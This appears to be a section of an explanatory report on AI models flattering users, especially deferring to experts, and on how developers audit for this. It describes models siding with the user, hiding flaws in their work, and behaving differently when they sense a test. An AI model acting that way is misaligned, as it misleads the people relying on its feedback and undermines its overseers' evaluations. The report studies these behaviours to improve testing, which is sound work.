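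Blinding is harder when the author is the user, who may reveal their credentials to the model by writing, for example, "I'm a professor, and this is my proof." The system could remove that sentence and have a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the proof.

Christian and Mazor tested a similar arrangement on 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about dishes. The model always received both sides' accounts, and only the label identifying the user's side changed. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, and telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person instead. Showing it a blinded copy's answer worked better, but it still followed the copy more often when the copy sided with the user (83% of the time) than when it didn't (76%).

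A review system should probably use a blinded copy of the model, which doesn't know who the author is, to list the flaws, and send that list straight to the author. The model that knows who the author is could add explanations suited to the author's level, but it shouldn't edit the list. Ordinary software should remove identifying details where possible, because models do it unreliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 sometimes chose to consult a blinded copy of itself, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of those requests.

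### What developers test

Some developers already test for flattery and omissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit with about 2,100 scenarios. In roughly 4,100 sessions, one model played the user and probed the new model, and another judged the conversation on several dozen measures. One measure was sycophancy, defined as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Another was failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important, which could include a serious flaw in their work.

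The audit also checks for the opposite fault, an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone, which Anthropic calls being a "wet blanket". This check is useful because reducing flattery can make a model too negative. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models but more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more discouraging.

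None of these measures compares how the model reviews the same work by a junior and a senior author. Another measure, accepting unverifiable claims of authority, tests only whether such claims persuade the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. The published scores are averages over all the scenarios, many of which don't involve feedback, so a model that hid flaws only from experts could still score well. The judge also reads any credentials the user mentions in the conversation, so they could bias it too.

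Outsiders can build a more specific test with public tools. Anthropic released its auditing tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has 38 built-in measures, each scored from 1 to 10, and lets users add their own. Another Anthropic tool, Bloom, generates tests for any behaviour the user chooses, which could include deference to experts.

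To test for deference with these tools, an auditor would need to run matched conversations that differ only in the author's standing. Adding a "deference" score wouldn't be enough, because the auditor can't tell from a single conversation what the model would have told a different author. Petri's simulated user normally improvises, so the auditor would also have to keep the work and the user's messages the same in both conversations.

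A model may also behave better if it realises it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. A prompt that introduces a short function as the work of a principal security engineer may look like a test of deference. An auditor can make the test less obvious by putting the job title where the reviewer would normally see it, such as in the description of a code change, and by mixing test samples with ordinary work.
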